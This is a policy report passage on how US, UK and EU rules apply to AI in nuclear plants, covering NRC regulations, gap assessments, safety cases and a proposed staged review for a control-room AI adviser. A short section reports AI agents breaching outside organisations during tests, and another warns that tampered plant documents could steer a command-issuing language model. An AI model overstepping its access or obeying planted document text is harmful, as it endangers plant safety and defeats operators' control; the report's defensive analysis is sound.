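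A protection system has several parallel channels so that it still works if one fails. This works for pumps and relays, which mostly wear out at different times. But if all the channels run the same program, a programming error can disable them together when a rare event exposes it. The NRC's guidance for its reviewers, *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19*, refers to "latent design defects" in its title. The NRC is less concerned about analog equipment, because it has no software and engineers can't combine as many functions in one device.

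A 1993 policy required applicants to analyse each such failure. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or another function that would serve. Dorman's staff proposed letting applicants argue instead that a failure was sufficiently prevented or mitigated, or that it was sufficiently unimportant to risk. NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* contains an edited version of the text. The staff largely kept the requirement that the control room have independent displays and manual controls for critical functions such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core.

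The staff were willing to calculate how much accident risk rises if the software is assumed to fail. For the most safety-significant equipment, they refused to accept arguments that good design makes such a failure improbable, because experience was "insufficient to establish confidence in quantifying the probability". They were considering conventional software, which engineers write line by line and can inspect, and those arguments would be harder to make for a learned component.

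The industry thinks the caution has gone too far. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues that the concerns behind the 1993 policy have been addressed and no longer apply. Caution has also had a downside. Dorman himself credits digital equipment with better reliability, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) blames regulatory barriers for largely preventing plants from modernising their main safety controls. But the trade association's argument depends on decades of experience with digital equipment, and learned software has no such record in protection systems.

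In January 2026, the NRC allowed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Limerick is the first operating US plant allowed to make so broad a change, according to NRC (2026). *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) lists a "diverse protection system" that runs on a separate control platform, so the project doesn't rely on the new system alone.

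### The one-way wall around the plant

A bounded design also depends on outsiders being unable to change its limits or send it commands. US nuclear plants protect their control and safety computers mainly by isolating them from outside networks. According to the NRC's *Cybersecurity* page, computers that monitor and control safety systems, or help the reactor operate, have no connection to external communications. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes plants as "islands of operation" from which data travels only outwards. For example, an engineer in the office can see a pump's temperature but can't send the pump a message.

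The separation between office systems and plant systems may be less complete in practice. Bye writes that they have no direct link but may have a weak one. People also carry information between them in work orders and on portable devices, which is why plants control the use of memory sticks and laptops.

Remote control requires a connection that can carry commands in from outside the plant. For their experiment, Purdue's engineers sensibly confined outside commands to a separate test rig. A company running a commercial reactor from another city would have to send commands to the real controls. The reactor's protection would then depend on encryption, passwords and correctly configured software instead of hardware that can't carry incoming messages. NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* also notes that the agency currently has no cyber security requirements for research reactors, so the experiment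 shows little about what a power plant would have to prove.

If one remote control room or cloud service handled ten small reactors, a single intrusion or outage could affect all ten. Each reactor would need local limits and a local protection system that no remote command could alter.

The wording of a maintenance report can influence a language model but not a conventional controller, which reads measurements. A plant's documents come from many people, including contractors and suppliers. If the program that reads them can also issue commands, a mistaken or tampered document could affect equipment. Lee and White expect attackers to find more vulnerabilities in AI than in conventional software because AI is much more complex.

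PUR-1's interface already puts the two functions side by side, although Theos and colleagues don't describe its document assistant as issuing commands. A commercial plant could keep them apart by giving the document assistant no access to the controls, so that its answers can affect equipment only through a person or a bounded controller.

### AI agents that left their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

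These agents could write programs and use networks. A rod controller that can only output a number between −2 and 2 cannot reach another system in these ways, whatever its training has led it to do. The incidents are more relevant to the boundary between systems, because people had set up the environment for Anthropic's tests wrongly. A plant would have to test its separation directly, and repeat the test after every change to the network. The incidents are also more relevant to office tools than to rod controllers, because an assistant that searches records, drafts work orders and calls other programs is much more like the companies' agents.

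## Which rules already apply, and where are the gaps?

US nuclear rules already require some of the limits and separations that a bounded design needs, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* notes that the current framework "does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control". The rules apply to people, equipment and written procedures. An AI tool that formally changes none of these can go into use without the NRC seeing it first, even if it changes what people decide.

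The rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR, and engineers usually refer to them by number.

### Who may work the controls

Section 50.54 attaches conditions to every reactor's operating licence. Paragraphs (i) to (m) concern the operators, and the eCFR gives these operative words:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| (i) | The plant may not permit manipulation of the controls by "anyone who is not a licensed operator or senior operator". |
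| (j) | Staff may work other equipment that can affect reactivity or power "only with the knowledge and consent of an operator or senior operator" at the controls. |
| (k) | A licensed person must be "present at the controls at all times" while the plant operates. |
| (l) | Licensed senior operators must direct the operators' licensed activities. |
| (m) | Each shift must have a minimum number of licensed people. |

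Part 55 in the eCFR defines an operator as an "individual" licensed by the NRC, so software can't be one. Under the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, a licence can't be transferred and covers only the facility and controls it specifies.

These rules don't clearly stop software from moving a control rod. Conventional automatic systems have moved rods for decades, presumably on the view that an operator who switches the rods to automatic is still in charge of them. Part 55 defines "controls" and "operator" but not "manipulation", so a plant could argue that a learned controller is one more piece of automatic equipment. A critic could answer that operators know the rule a conventional controller follows, and can't meaningfully supervise movements they can't predict. Paragraph (j) gives the critic some support because it requires the operator's knowledge as well as consent, but it applies only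 to equipment other than the controls, such as a feedwater pump.

The staffing rule is much clearer. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Two running reactors that share a control room need at least two senior operators and three operators. These minimums stay the same when software does more of the work, so an existing plant can't use AI to cut its licensed crew below them unless the NRC makes an exception. The table of minimum crews stops at three reactors, so it doesn't cover one crew that runs ten microreactors.

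Remote operation would also be difficult under these rules. An operator in another city might count as "present at the controls" if the control panel were there too. But the plant must still have a senior operator at the site, responsible for overall operation, whenever any of its reactors contains fuel.

In an emergency, a plant may depart from its technical specifications if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would clearly protect the public as well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. An AI adviser could recommend the departure but couldn't authorise it.

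None of these paragraphs limits what operators may read before they act, so a crew could comply with them all while following every suggestion from an AI adviser.

### When a plant may change itself

Under section 50.59, the rule on plant changes, staff compare each change with the final safety analysis report, the plant's official description of its equipment and the accidents it can withstand. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as a modification that "affects a design function, method of performing or controlling the function", or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The rule also covers procedures that contain information from the safety report, including "assumed operator actions and response times".

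The plant must obtain a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often accidents or equipment malfunctions happen, or in how much harm they do. Two cover changes that could create a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The last two cover the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the plant's approved methods of analysis.

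Plant staff apply these criteria themselves. They keep a written evaluation and, at least every 24 months, send the NRC a brief description of each change. The agency could therefore first learn of a change two years after the plant made it. If staff screen the change out at an early step, they have no full evaluation to summarise.

### Quality assurance, protection systems and cyber security

Appendix B to Part 50 sets the quality assurance rules. According to the copy at CustomsMobile, it applies to "all activities affecting the safety-related functions" of equipment, including purchasing, operating, maintaining and repairing. Because the rules cover activities, they apply to an engineer who uses a search tool to prepare the repair of an emergency pump, even if the tool is ordinary office software.

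Two of the appendix's criteria matter especially for AI. Criterion III requires someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design, which would make it hard to rely on one AI agent to check another. Criterion XVI requires plants to identify and correct defects promptly. If sorting software marked a leak in an emergency pump as routine, the plant would still be responsible for the delayed repair.

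Automatic sorting might also need approval beforehand. If a plant's quality assurance programme commits the plant to having qualified people review every condition report, letting software handle half of them instead could reduce that commitment. Section 50.54(a) requires the NRC to approve reductions before they take effect, but according to the eCFR, a change is treated as accepted after 60 days if the NRC hasn't replied. A plant whose programme doesn't include that commitment wouldn't need approval.

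Section 50.55a(h), which covers protection systems, makes certain standards of the engineering society IEEE legally binding. NRC's *Criteria for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* lists editions from 1968, 1971 and 1991. Among other things, the standards require that failures in other equipment not prevent the protection system from working. Plants with construction permits from before 1971 must instead have protection systems consistent with the terms on which they were licensed, as NRC (2015) explains in draft guidance for reviewers. Both Diablo Canyon reactors are in this group, with permits from 1968 and 1970. The IEEE standards are of little help in judging a learned component because they contain no test for whether its training data were adequate.

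Section 73.54 requires "high assurance" that plants protect their digital systems against cyber attack. eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* applies this duty to systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and to supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Plants must evaluate changes to protected systems before making them. Under section 50.54(p), they also need the NRC's approval for any change that would make their cyber security plan less effective.

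A line that carries commands from a remote control room would very probably need that approval. The rule concerns attacks, so it is less useful against ordinary AI mistakes, such as a language model misreading a maintenance record that nobody has tampered with.

### Three uses of AI under these rules

The table applies the wording of the rules to three uses. The answer at a real plant would depend on its licence and safety report.

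| Rule | Document search | Control-room advice | Learned rod control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operators** (50.54, Part 55) | No effect | A licensed person must take the action | A licensed person must stay at the controls |
| **Plant changes** (50.59) | Normally outside the rule | Depends on what the procedures and safety report describe | Full evaluation needed, amendment likely |
| **Quality assurance** (Appendix B) | Covers safety-related work done with the tool | Covers advice that affects safety-related equipment | Covers any effect on safety-related equipment |
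| **Protection systems** (50.55a(h)) | No effect | Applies if the software is connected to the protection system | The controller must not be able to disable protection |
| **Cyber security** (73.54) | Often outside the rule | Applies to connections with protected systems | Probably applies |
| **NRC review beforehand?** | Normally none | Uncertain | Probably |

Document search normally doesn't need prior review because the safety report doesn't describe how engineers look for old records. That makes sense for a training manual, but less so when an engineer uses the results to decide whether a damaged pump would still work in an accident. Even then, none of these rules requires the plant to reclassify the tool.

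Control-room advice is the hardest case. Suppose the safety report assumes that operators will isolate a broken steam generator tube within 30 minutes. One plant rewrites its procedure so that the crew must consult an AI adviser before taking this step. This changes a procedure that contains an assumed operator action, so staff must check whether the consultation could delay the crew. A second plant installs the same software on a spare screen and calls it optional. Its written procedure stays the same, so its staff may conclude that section 50.59 doesn't apply.

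Both crews could read the same wrong diagnosis at the same moment. A careful screener at the second plant might decide that even an optional screen affects how operators perform the assumed action. But under the rule, the plant makes this judgment, so an AI adviser could influence operating decisions without prior NRC review.

The review is harder to avoid with learned rod control. The safety report describes the existing controller and analyses accidents in which rods withdraw by mistake. Plant staff would have to show that the new controller causes no more than a minimal increase in such accidents. Lee and White pointed out that no method yet exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail. The staff could make a better case if conventional equipment limited every rod movement, because the safety argument would then depend mainly on the limiter.

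The rules are less strict for some learned controllers. A plant could probably install Bye's trained level controller, without asking anyone for approval, on a tank that has no safety role and doesn't appear in the safety report.

### The 2024 gap assessment

The NRC commissioned a study of these questions from the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Texas. Work began in June 2023, and the report came out in October 2024. It covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, according to the agency's page on its preparations for AI. Regulatory guides aren't binding. They describe methods the NRC's reviewers will accept for meeting the rules.

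The institute started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it asked three questions about each one: whether AI could be used within the guide's subject, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate help in evaluating the AI. The researchers then looked for conflicts in the regulations themselves. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, roughly one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories:

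| Category | The potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person will do something that software could do. |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance for judging calculations made with AI. |
| Testing before and during start-up | AI may need tests that the guide doesn't include. |
| Habitability | The guide is about keeping the control room fit for people, which matters less if the plant runs itself. |
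| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do this routine work. This category contains the most guides. |
| Safety-related software | Existing guides are adequate but may need additions for AI. |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves tasks for certified professionals. |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should practise, or how AI should hand control back to them. |

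An invented example shows how an implied manual action causes trouble. A guide advises that, after a pump starts, "the operator should verify adequate flow". The plant lets software read the flow meter and record the result. The plant has followed the guide if the aim is only to have the flow checked, but not if the aim is to have a person judge it. An operator who looks at the meter may also notice that the pump is unusually loud or that a second gauge shows a different reading, and the guide may depend on this without stating it.

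The institute found that most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it. They also usually leave the method of calculation open. Two exceptions are the rules on modelling emergency core cooling and on how easily reactor metal fractures, which call for models based on physics. A plant couldn't simply replace those models with a neural network trained on past results.

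Existing AI standards wouldn't fill the gaps. None is widely accepted, and most concern subjects such as ethics and transparency, from which it is hard to derive practical advice. The institute recommended writing new general guides instead of adding a passage on AI to each existing guide. The new guides would cover data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the documentation of AI calculations. The institute also suggested studying other federal agencies and running a pilot programme.

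The NRC concluded that its framework was "generally sufficient to accommodate" AI. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who later presented the working group's results, called the rules "fairly flexible", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). That conclusion is fair as to whether plants may use AI, but flexible rules give a reviewer little help in deciding when to refuse, and many of the gaps concern that decision. The review also started from existing guides, so it was less likely to find a use of AI that no guide covers, such as the optional adviser on a spare screen.

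### The working group's choice and what followed

An NRC working group considered the institute's recommendations. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, told a public workshop that the group had examined nine options. It preferred five kinds of guidance, ranging from an informal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. The four less desirable options were to revise the old guides one by one, rely on outside standards, change nothing, or write a new regulation.

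The group based this ranking on the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology. It recommended that each subject area choose its own form of guidance, starting with topics where AI will soon affect regulated work, such as equipment monitoring or cyber security. For example, inspectors might need only a desk guide, while reviewers of a cyber security plan would need something else.

This is a reasonable way to begin, because a regulation takes years to write and AI products change every few months. But an AI adviser spans several topics, including maintenance records, live measurements and human factors, so each group of specialists could leave part of the problem to another. Guidance also can't require a plant to submit a change that section 50.59 lets it make alone, although a new regulation could.

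Dennis acknowledged that without guidance it is hard for applicants and reviewers to judge whether an application is complete. He asked the industry whether it would prefer NRC guidance or an industry-led approach. A year earlier, companies had asked for "regulatory sandboxes" in which they and the NRC could work together on AI for safety-related uses, according to Lamb's agency memo, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop*.

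Progress since then has been slow. The working group expected that an exercise with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories would produce ways to evaluate several uses of AI. The NRC agenda for a March 2026 symposium lists a review of the draft report. NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, is about improving the agency's own use of AI, as its chief AI officer explains in the opening letter.

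In its advance notice, the NRC (2026) promised news on "regulatory readiness" at the workshop of September 15, 2026. Afterwards, it said the workshop had covered the agency's own AI tools and "progress on regulatory and technical considerations". The agency lists a steering committee, this workshop and the strategic plan as its AI accomplishments. None of these specifies what evidence a plant would need for an AI adviser.

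### Part 53 and the proposal of July 2026

Developers of new reactors can now use Part 53, which bases its requirements on risk instead of assuming a large water-cooled reactor. It took effect on April 29, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Plans Fall Meetings on Nuclear Rules and Safety*. Existing plants such as Diablo Canyon stay under Part 50.

Part 53 explicitly gives automation a role in load-following. It permits load-following if at least one safeguard can immediately refuse an unsafe request. The eCFR lists three acceptable safeguards: a protection system with extra-cautious settings, "an automated control system", or a licensed person. Because the list is joined by "or", software alone can make the refusal. The rule doesn't specify whether that software may be a learned system.

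The staffing rules also distinguish between plants by how much they depend on people. The NRC's 2024 proposal let applicants justify their own staffing plan instead of using the fixed table. Plants that could handle accidents without human action could use "generally licensed" operators, who work under a general licence in the regulation rather than individual licences from the NRC. The adopted text keeps this type of operator. Microreactor developers therefore have a better chance of running with a small crew than they would under Part 50.

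Remote operation gets some indirect help from the cyber security rule for Part 53 plants. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* lets these plants choose a cyber security programme "commensurate with the potential consequences" of an attack. The programme must provide "reasonable assurance" rather than the "high assurance" required of older plants. This could make it easier for a company to justify a link for sending commands to a tiny reactor from off site, but the company would still have to satisfy the NRC about who watches the reactor and from where.

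Another reform would affect existing plants. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures, described in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. One measure would let plants use calculated accident risk when they decide under section 50.59 whether a change needs approval. They would estimate, for instance, how much the change adds to the yearly chance of reactor core damage. They would also consider safety margins and whether several independent layers of protection remain.

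For an AI adviser, the calculation might look like this:

$$\Delta F = f \times q \times b$$

*F* is the frequency of core damage, *f* is how often the crew consults the adviser during a disturbance, *q* is the chance that it leads them into a harmful action, and *b* is the chance that the remaining safeguards then fail. Suppose the plant's existing estimate is one core damage accident in 50,000 years, *f* is once a year and *b* is one in a thousand. The adviser then raises the estimated risk by 5 per cent if *q* is one in a thousand, and doubles it if *q* is one in fifty.

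A simulator experiment with eight crews couldn't distinguish between these two cases. A plant that chose the lower figure could conclude that it needed no approval, and the NRC might not see the reasoning until much later. The measure could still improve safety by letting engineers and reviewers spend less time on trivial changes. It suits pumps and valves, which have long failure records, but is currently a poor fit for AI.

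Two other measures could make AI easier to introduce. Plants could change some methods of safety analysis without prior approval if they used an NRC-approved programme for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. The NRC would then review the checking process instead of each model, so the process would need to detect a learned model's errors in unfamiliar conditions. A new Appendix T would offer some applicants an alternative to Appendix B, with requirements graded by risk and less oversight of suppliers where the NRC considers this appropriate.

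All of this remains a proposal. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that he wanted the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Why California can do little

California politicians raised the first public questions about AI at Diablo Canyon, but federal law leaves the state little power to act on them. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. PG&E had challenged a 1976 California law that blocked new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

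California won because the court accepted that the law had an economic purpose, since plants with nowhere to send their waste could become expensive or have to close. But the court held that the federal government had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers expressly given to the states. California would have lost if it had justified the same law by the danger of radiation.

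A state law that banned AI from Diablo Canyon's control room to prevent accidents would therefore almost certainly fail. The same ban might fail even if its purpose were economic. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court explained that federal law also displaces state laws that directly and substantially affect plant operators' decisions about radiological safety. A rule on which software may advise the crew would probably do so.

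State utility regulators can question whether customers should pay for an AI system. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee can investigate an AI tool but can't order PG&E to remove it.

California can also ask the NRC to act, or request a hearing when PG&E applies for a licence amendment. But if PG&E's staff decide under section 50.59 that an AI tool needs no amendment, the state has no application to contest. The stronger government standards Wiener wants would therefore have to be mainly federal.

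### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates AI according to how it is used, and these rules apply alongside each member country's nuclear rules. The EU's 2024 AI Act treats certain uses as "high-risk", including safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Act doesn't name nuclear reactors in this category, but a safety component can be any part whose failure would endanger people's health or safety, and a machine-learning system that controls a power reactor fits that description.

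It is somewhat unclear which AI systems count as safety components of infrastructure, because an explanatory passage in the Act describes these as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. An AI system that warns of a leak clearly fits that description. A rod controller keeps the plant running, so its supplier could argue that it is ordinary operating equipment. That argument seems weak when a failure could harm people, and explanatory passages don't override the Act's definitions. A document search tool would normally not count as a safety component, while whether a control-room adviser does would depend on its intended use.

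The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which none of the US rules discussed here mentions. But the Act sets no limit on the share of wrong recommendations that people may miss, so a supplier could provide a warning and a stop button without showing that operators would heed the warning or press the button in time.

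These duties were due to apply to uses such as electricity supply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

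## What review should come before each step?

US rules may let a plant give its operators an AI adviser without asking the NRC first, so the plant's own review could be the only one. Regulators have published principles for such reviews and practised on hypothetical applications, but none has set out the steps that should come between an engineer's search tool and an adviser in the control room.

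### The principles of the three regulators

The principles that Lee and White drew up in 2024 for the Canadian, British and US regulators are the closest thing to a common starting point. They are neither requirements nor official guidance. If one country accepts a use of AI, the others may still make their own assessment.

Lee and White sort uses by how much harm a failure could do and how much of the decision the AI takes:

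| | A person decides, with help from AI | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure would do little or no harm** | The plant has the most freedom. | The plant must maintain the software and control changes to it. |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must check the output thoroughly before acting on it. Example: software that helps design or maintain safety systems. | The AI must work properly, or sturdier equipment must deal with its failure. Example: AI-optimised control and protection. |

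An AI adviser in the control room is hard to place in this table. It leaves the decision to a person, but Lee and White's main test for serious uses is whether people have time to verify the output. Operators may not have that time during a disturbance, so a plant should review the adviser as strictly as software that acts alone.

Lee and White use a control-room aid as one of their examples. They would expect the plant to collect the existing standards for control rooms, software and equipment classification, find where these don't fit AI, and then cover the remaining risk with other safeguards.

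The principles on human factors start with how work is divided between people and software. Giving a task to software creates the new task of monitoring it. The plant should decide in advance how operators will notice that the AI needs intervention, how they will take over, and when they may hand the task back. Training has to cover all of this, and the plant should keep a minimum qualification level for jobs that AI supports.

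Life-cycle management deals with changes after installation. The plant's data may stop resembling the training data (data drift), or the model may stop matching the process it represents (model drift). Retraining can correct either problem but may introduce new errors. Moving the software elsewhere is also a change. Lee and White give the example of a camera system trained to spot fires in a building with no safety role. A plant might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions differ from the training conditions.

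Lee and White doubt that testing alone could give significant assurance for most AI systems, because the systems are too complex. They want plants to document how the AI may fail and what would stop a failure from causing harm. In nuclear engineering, that document is usually a safety case.

### How a safety case for a learned component works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) practised building such arguments with four nuclear companies, other regulators and the University of York. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the mock cases rested on three claims:

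- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them at the start.
- The system will go on meeting them.

York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), was one of the project's inputs. It divides the work into six stages. Developers define the component's role in the larger system, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, justify the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the system. At each stage they write down what they claim and why the evidence supports it. If the evidence is too weak, they go back to an earlier stage.

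In one of ONR's examples, software would be the first to inspect X-ray images of welds. A bad weld could leak radioactive material. One model looks for defects, and another judges whether each defect needs action. A radiographer reviews every image the software flags as needing action but only a sample of those it clears, so a defect that the software misses will probably go unreviewed. The developers have to state the software's role in the inspection before they can set a sensible requirement for it.

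The current industry standard is a 90 per cent chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95 per cent confidence, and the two models together must meet it. If each model handled 90 per cent of defects correctly and their errors were independent, the pair would handle only 81 per cent correctly.

Good manufacturing produces few defects, so images of them are scarce. Developers may need to use artificial images or images from other applications, and the safety case must then explain why these resemble real welds closely enough. In this project, all the training and test images showed defects, so the tests couldn't measure how often the software would waste the radiographer's time by flagging sound welds.

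Verifying this software takes fewer trials than verifying a protection system, because the reliability target is lower. Finding all of 29 defects not used in training would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the software detects at least 90% of defects, because software with a 90% detection rate would find all 29 only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If it misses one, the test needs 46 defects in total. The model is fixed after training, but new X-ray equipment or a different metal could change the images, so the claim that it will keep performing this well needs separate evidence. ONR wants plants to decide in advance which changes require full revalidation.

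Waste sorting also shows why the case has to cover the whole system. At present, people sort certain radioactive waste by hand and check it with gamma detectors, and none of it goes to the wrong place. The software that might take over the visual search finds about 80 per cent of the items it should. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, would check the items the software picks out. According to ONR, that detector would catch wrongly selected items but might never check the one in five that the software missed.

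ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with British rules, but it had limited information and did not approve any of them. The models it chose do a single task and don't learn in service, which makes them easier to validate than generative AI. Research that ONR commissioned found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, although combining AI with conventional equipment could work in many applications.

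### Two rehearsals of a nuclear review

#### The NRC's tabletop exercise

The NRC and two national laboratories rehearsed a US review using a hypothetical application. Argonne prepared the application and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it, according to *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025), presented at an NRC workshop. The application concerned software that monitors a purification system for liquid sodium, which cools some advanced reactors. The system includes a cold trap, which cools the sodium so that impurities crystallise out.

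The software uses a physics-based model to predict what the sensors should read, and treats a difference between prediction and measurement as a symptom. A reasoning program then ranks the possible faults by probability. For two faults *A* and *B* and a symptom *s*, the calculation is

$$\frac{P(A \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The reviewers were right to ask how the developers had set the starting probability of each fault, because these probabilities can change which fault the program ranks as more likely. Suppose a certain temperature reading is three times as likely with a blocked trap as with a faulty thermometer, but thermometers fail nine times as often as traps block. If these are the only possible faults, the program puts the chance of a faulty thermometer at 75 per cent. If the developers had assumed that both faults were equally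 common, it would have put the chance of a blocked trap at 75 per cent.

The evaluation had two steps. The reviewers first judged whether the application was ready for review by rating it on a four-level scale in each of five areas: performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability. For performance, the lowest level means nobody knows how well the software works. The second level requires a test on a broad benchmark, the third a test on the specific task, and the highest a test with the people who will use it, along with strong estimates of uncertainty.

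The second step was the safety evaluation. The reviewers asked how the developers had separated training data from test data, and how removing a faulty sensor affected the results. They also asked many questions about daily use, such as when the plant would recalibrate the software and how its warnings would fit into maintenance procedures. Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should consider these questions during research, and that applicants would be more thorough if they knew the criteria in advance.

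They also pointed out that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. But they left for future work how to determine the required accuracy from its effect on safety, which a plant most needs to know before setting a pass mark. Their slides include no rating of the mock application or decision on it. They expected to publish a report in early 2026, and NRC scheduled a review of the draft for March 12. The final report doesn't appear to be out yet.

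#### RegLab

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar exercise called the International RegLab Project. It lasts from March 2025 to September 2027, according to the NEA's *International Regulatory Sandbox* (2025). Regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US support it, as does a South Korean research institute.

The first cycle examined a hypothetical AI system that watches live plant data for anything unusual. Participants wrote a mock safety, security, safeguards and environmental case and studied it over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They concluded that an AI system's explanations of its output are useful but not enough where failure could seriously affect safety, so several independent layers of protection are still necessary. NEA's *International RegLab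 Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* also lists good data as essential. The data must represent the conditions in which the plant will use the software, so a large quantity isn't enough by itself.

RegLab's participants recommended working groups on testing standards, the practical limits of AI, and training for developers and users. These priorities are sensible, but they also show how much is missing. The public accounts of RegLab and the NRC exercise describe monitoring software but don't mention a language model that advises a crew.

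### A troubleshooting assistant moves to the control room

Some of the technology for such an adviser is in development. At an NRC meeting that Iyengar (2026) introduced in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, Idaho National Laboratory described an AI "co-pilot" for system engineers. It uses alarm logs, condition reports and procedures to propose causes for a fault, assess the evidence for and against each, and rank them. Suppose engineers at a plant have used a similar assistant for two years, and managers now want it on a screen in the control room.

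Even after the two good years, ONR would require a new assessment of the safety case when software moves to a different use, although some of the earlier learning could speed it up. Iyengar also presented a graded approach to condition monitoring, in which scrutiny depends on how important the equipment is to risk, what a failure would lead to, how mature the technology is, and whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts. An assistant that diagnoses faults in emergency pumps with a new kind of AI would deserve close scrutiny on nearly all of these criteria.

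The order of the gates below and all the numbers are this report's proposals, and no regulator has published this sequence. The last column shows which parts have support in published guidance or research.

| Gate | Evidence required | Who judges | What sends it back | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written limits of use** | Permitted questions, time to check answers, effect of a wrong answer | Operations and licensing staff, an engineer outside the project, and the NRC if a licence amendment is needed | A dangerous answer that no independent safeguard would catch | Published: Lee and White, ONR |
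| **Off-line test on past events** | 300 unseen events without a dangerous answer | Experts with no tie to the vendor | Any dangerous answer | Published principle of independent testing; event test and numbers proposed here |
| **Shadow operation** | A year of live answers compared with what had really happened | Engineers outside the project | Bad data that the software accepts, or answers outside the limits | Proposed here |
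| **Simulator trials with crews** | Crew results with good advice, bad advice and no advice | Human factors specialists and operators from another plant | Crews that do worse with the assistant, or miss too much bad advice | Proposed here |
| **Limited use** | A record of every question, answer and action | The operations manager, with records open to NRC inspectors | A dangerous answer or an unannounced update | Published principle: ONR; details proposed here |
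| **Periodic renewal** | New tests after changes and every two years | The people who judged the earlier gates | Missing or failed tests | Published monitoring and revalidation; expiry date proposed here |

#### Written limits of use

The plant specifies in writing that the assistant may suggest causes for slow faults in the feedwater system, when the crew has at least 30 minutes to act. The assistant may name an approved procedure but may not write its own steps. The assistant's screen goes blank if the reactor trips.

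The plant also adds the assistant to a written control-room procedure that tells the crew when and how to consult it. If the assistant were only an optional screen, staff might not review it under section 50.59. The procedure gives them a specific change to assess and gives NRC inspectors a document to examine. If the assessment shows that the plant needs a licence amendment, the project waits until the NRC approves one.

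#### Off-line test on past events

Experts choose past faults whose causes are known and give the assistant only the information the crew had at the time. They must remove the report of each event, and any later reports that mention it, from the archive the assistant searches so that it can't look up the answer. The language model's training data may also include public records of the event, so recent events make better tests.

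The experts count dangerous answers separately from other errors. If the assistant blames a pump when the real cause is a valve beside it, the crew may lose two minutes, but if it calls a real leak a faulty gauge, they may leave the leak alone. If the assistant gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent events, the plant can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in a hundred is dangerous. Asking about one event in three ways helps check whether the wording changes the answer, but it still counts as one event.

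Once developers have studied an event to correct the software, that event is no longer unseen, so a retest after a failure needs new events. One plant won't have enough, so most would have to come from the industry's shared records.

#### Shadow operation

The assistant now receives live readings, but the crew can't see its answers. Engineers later compare those answers with what turned out to be wrong with the plant. Comparing them only with the crew's diagnosis isn't enough, because the crew may have been mistaken too.

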